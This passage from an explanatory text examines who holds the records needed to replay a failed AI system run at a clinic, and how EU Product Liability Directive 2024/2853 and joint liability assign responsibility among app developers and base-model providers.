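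Such records may include patients' details, so the clinic has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive text with a *hash*, a short code calculated from it. An investigator can use hashes to check whether two texts are identical, but the clinic cannot replay a step if it has stored the input only as a hash, because the model needs the original text.

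#### Why no single firm may have them all

One company's records, even if carefully kept, may not be enough to explain a failed run. The base-model provider has the intermediate versions of its model, the cloud company knows which server handled the request, the app's developer has the prompts and fine-tuning data, and the clinic has the patient's record and the complaint. Neumann and Singh point out that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages. The prompt itself may come from several parties, since the system can combine a user's words with stored preferences, the developer's instructions and the platform's rules.

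Publishing a model's weights lets an auditor study the model, but the auditor still may not know what the surrounding software added to its input or removed from its output.

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. The clinic may know its app developer but not the company that supplies the developer's base model, let alone the firms that supplied that company's data. The companies also have commercial reasons to keep their records private, and may be in different countries.

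The clinic has the best chance of changing this before it signs a contract, when it can require the developer to keep the records in the table for a fixed period, announce changes of model version, and help with replays after a serious failure. The developer needs similar terms from its own suppliers. Otherwise it may promise the clinic records that only the base-model provider can supply, or find that the provider has withdrawn the version involved in the failure.

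### Liability when contributions cannot be separated

Courts dealt with causes they could not separate long before AI. In the American case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it had come from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one of them could prove that he had not caused the injury, so they bore the loss if the cause remained unknown.

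The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, uses similar techniques for defective products, and it expressly covers software. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but in some situations the court must presume part of this:

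- If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, the court presumes that its product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

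The company can rebut each presumption, so it has a practical reason to keep good records. A developer may be able to show that its app did not cause an injury if it has the full trace and a set of replays, but it may have little evidence if it deleted the trace.

#### Component makers and joint liability

The Directive also applies to the makers of components, which can be intangible, such as a language model inside an app. A component's maker is liable if a defect in the component made the finished product defective, provided that the product's manufacturer included the component or agreed to its inclusion. The manufacturer remains liable too.

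When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, they are liable *jointly and severally*, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a patient is owed €100,000 for an injury caused by a faulty summary, and both the app's developer and the base-model provider are liable. The patient can recover the whole €100,000 from the developer, which can then seek a contribution from the provider under national law. The patient doesn't have to work out each company's share of the responsibility.

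The companies may still have to divide the cost between themselves, and the Directive has no formula for doing so. They could agree in their contract to use one, such as the Shapley value. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can also agree with that company not to recover any of the cost from it.

Joint liability does not make every supplier liable, however. Suppose the base model and the fine-tuning data are each sound, but together they produce dangerous summaries. The app may well be defective, because courts judge the finished product by the safety people are entitled to expect. But the base-model provider could argue that its component was not defective, or that the defect came from the design of the app. The company that combined the components is then the most likely to be liable, and it is usually the only one that could have tested the combination.

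A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer itself. Extensive fine-tuning could put a developer in this position, but courts will have to decide whether a particular round of fine-tuning is substantial enough.

#### When the new rules apply

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to govern older ones. EU countries have until the same date to write the new rules into national law, and a patient will sue under that national law. The Directive generally prevents countries from giving consumers more or less protection than it does, but it leaves them some choices. For example, in certain cases they can decide whether a manufacturer can escape liability because nobody could have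 discovered the defect at the time.

It also covers only some losses. A person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. If a bad summary only costs the clinic money, the clinic has to rely on its contract or other national law, and may still need to show which supplier's component failed.
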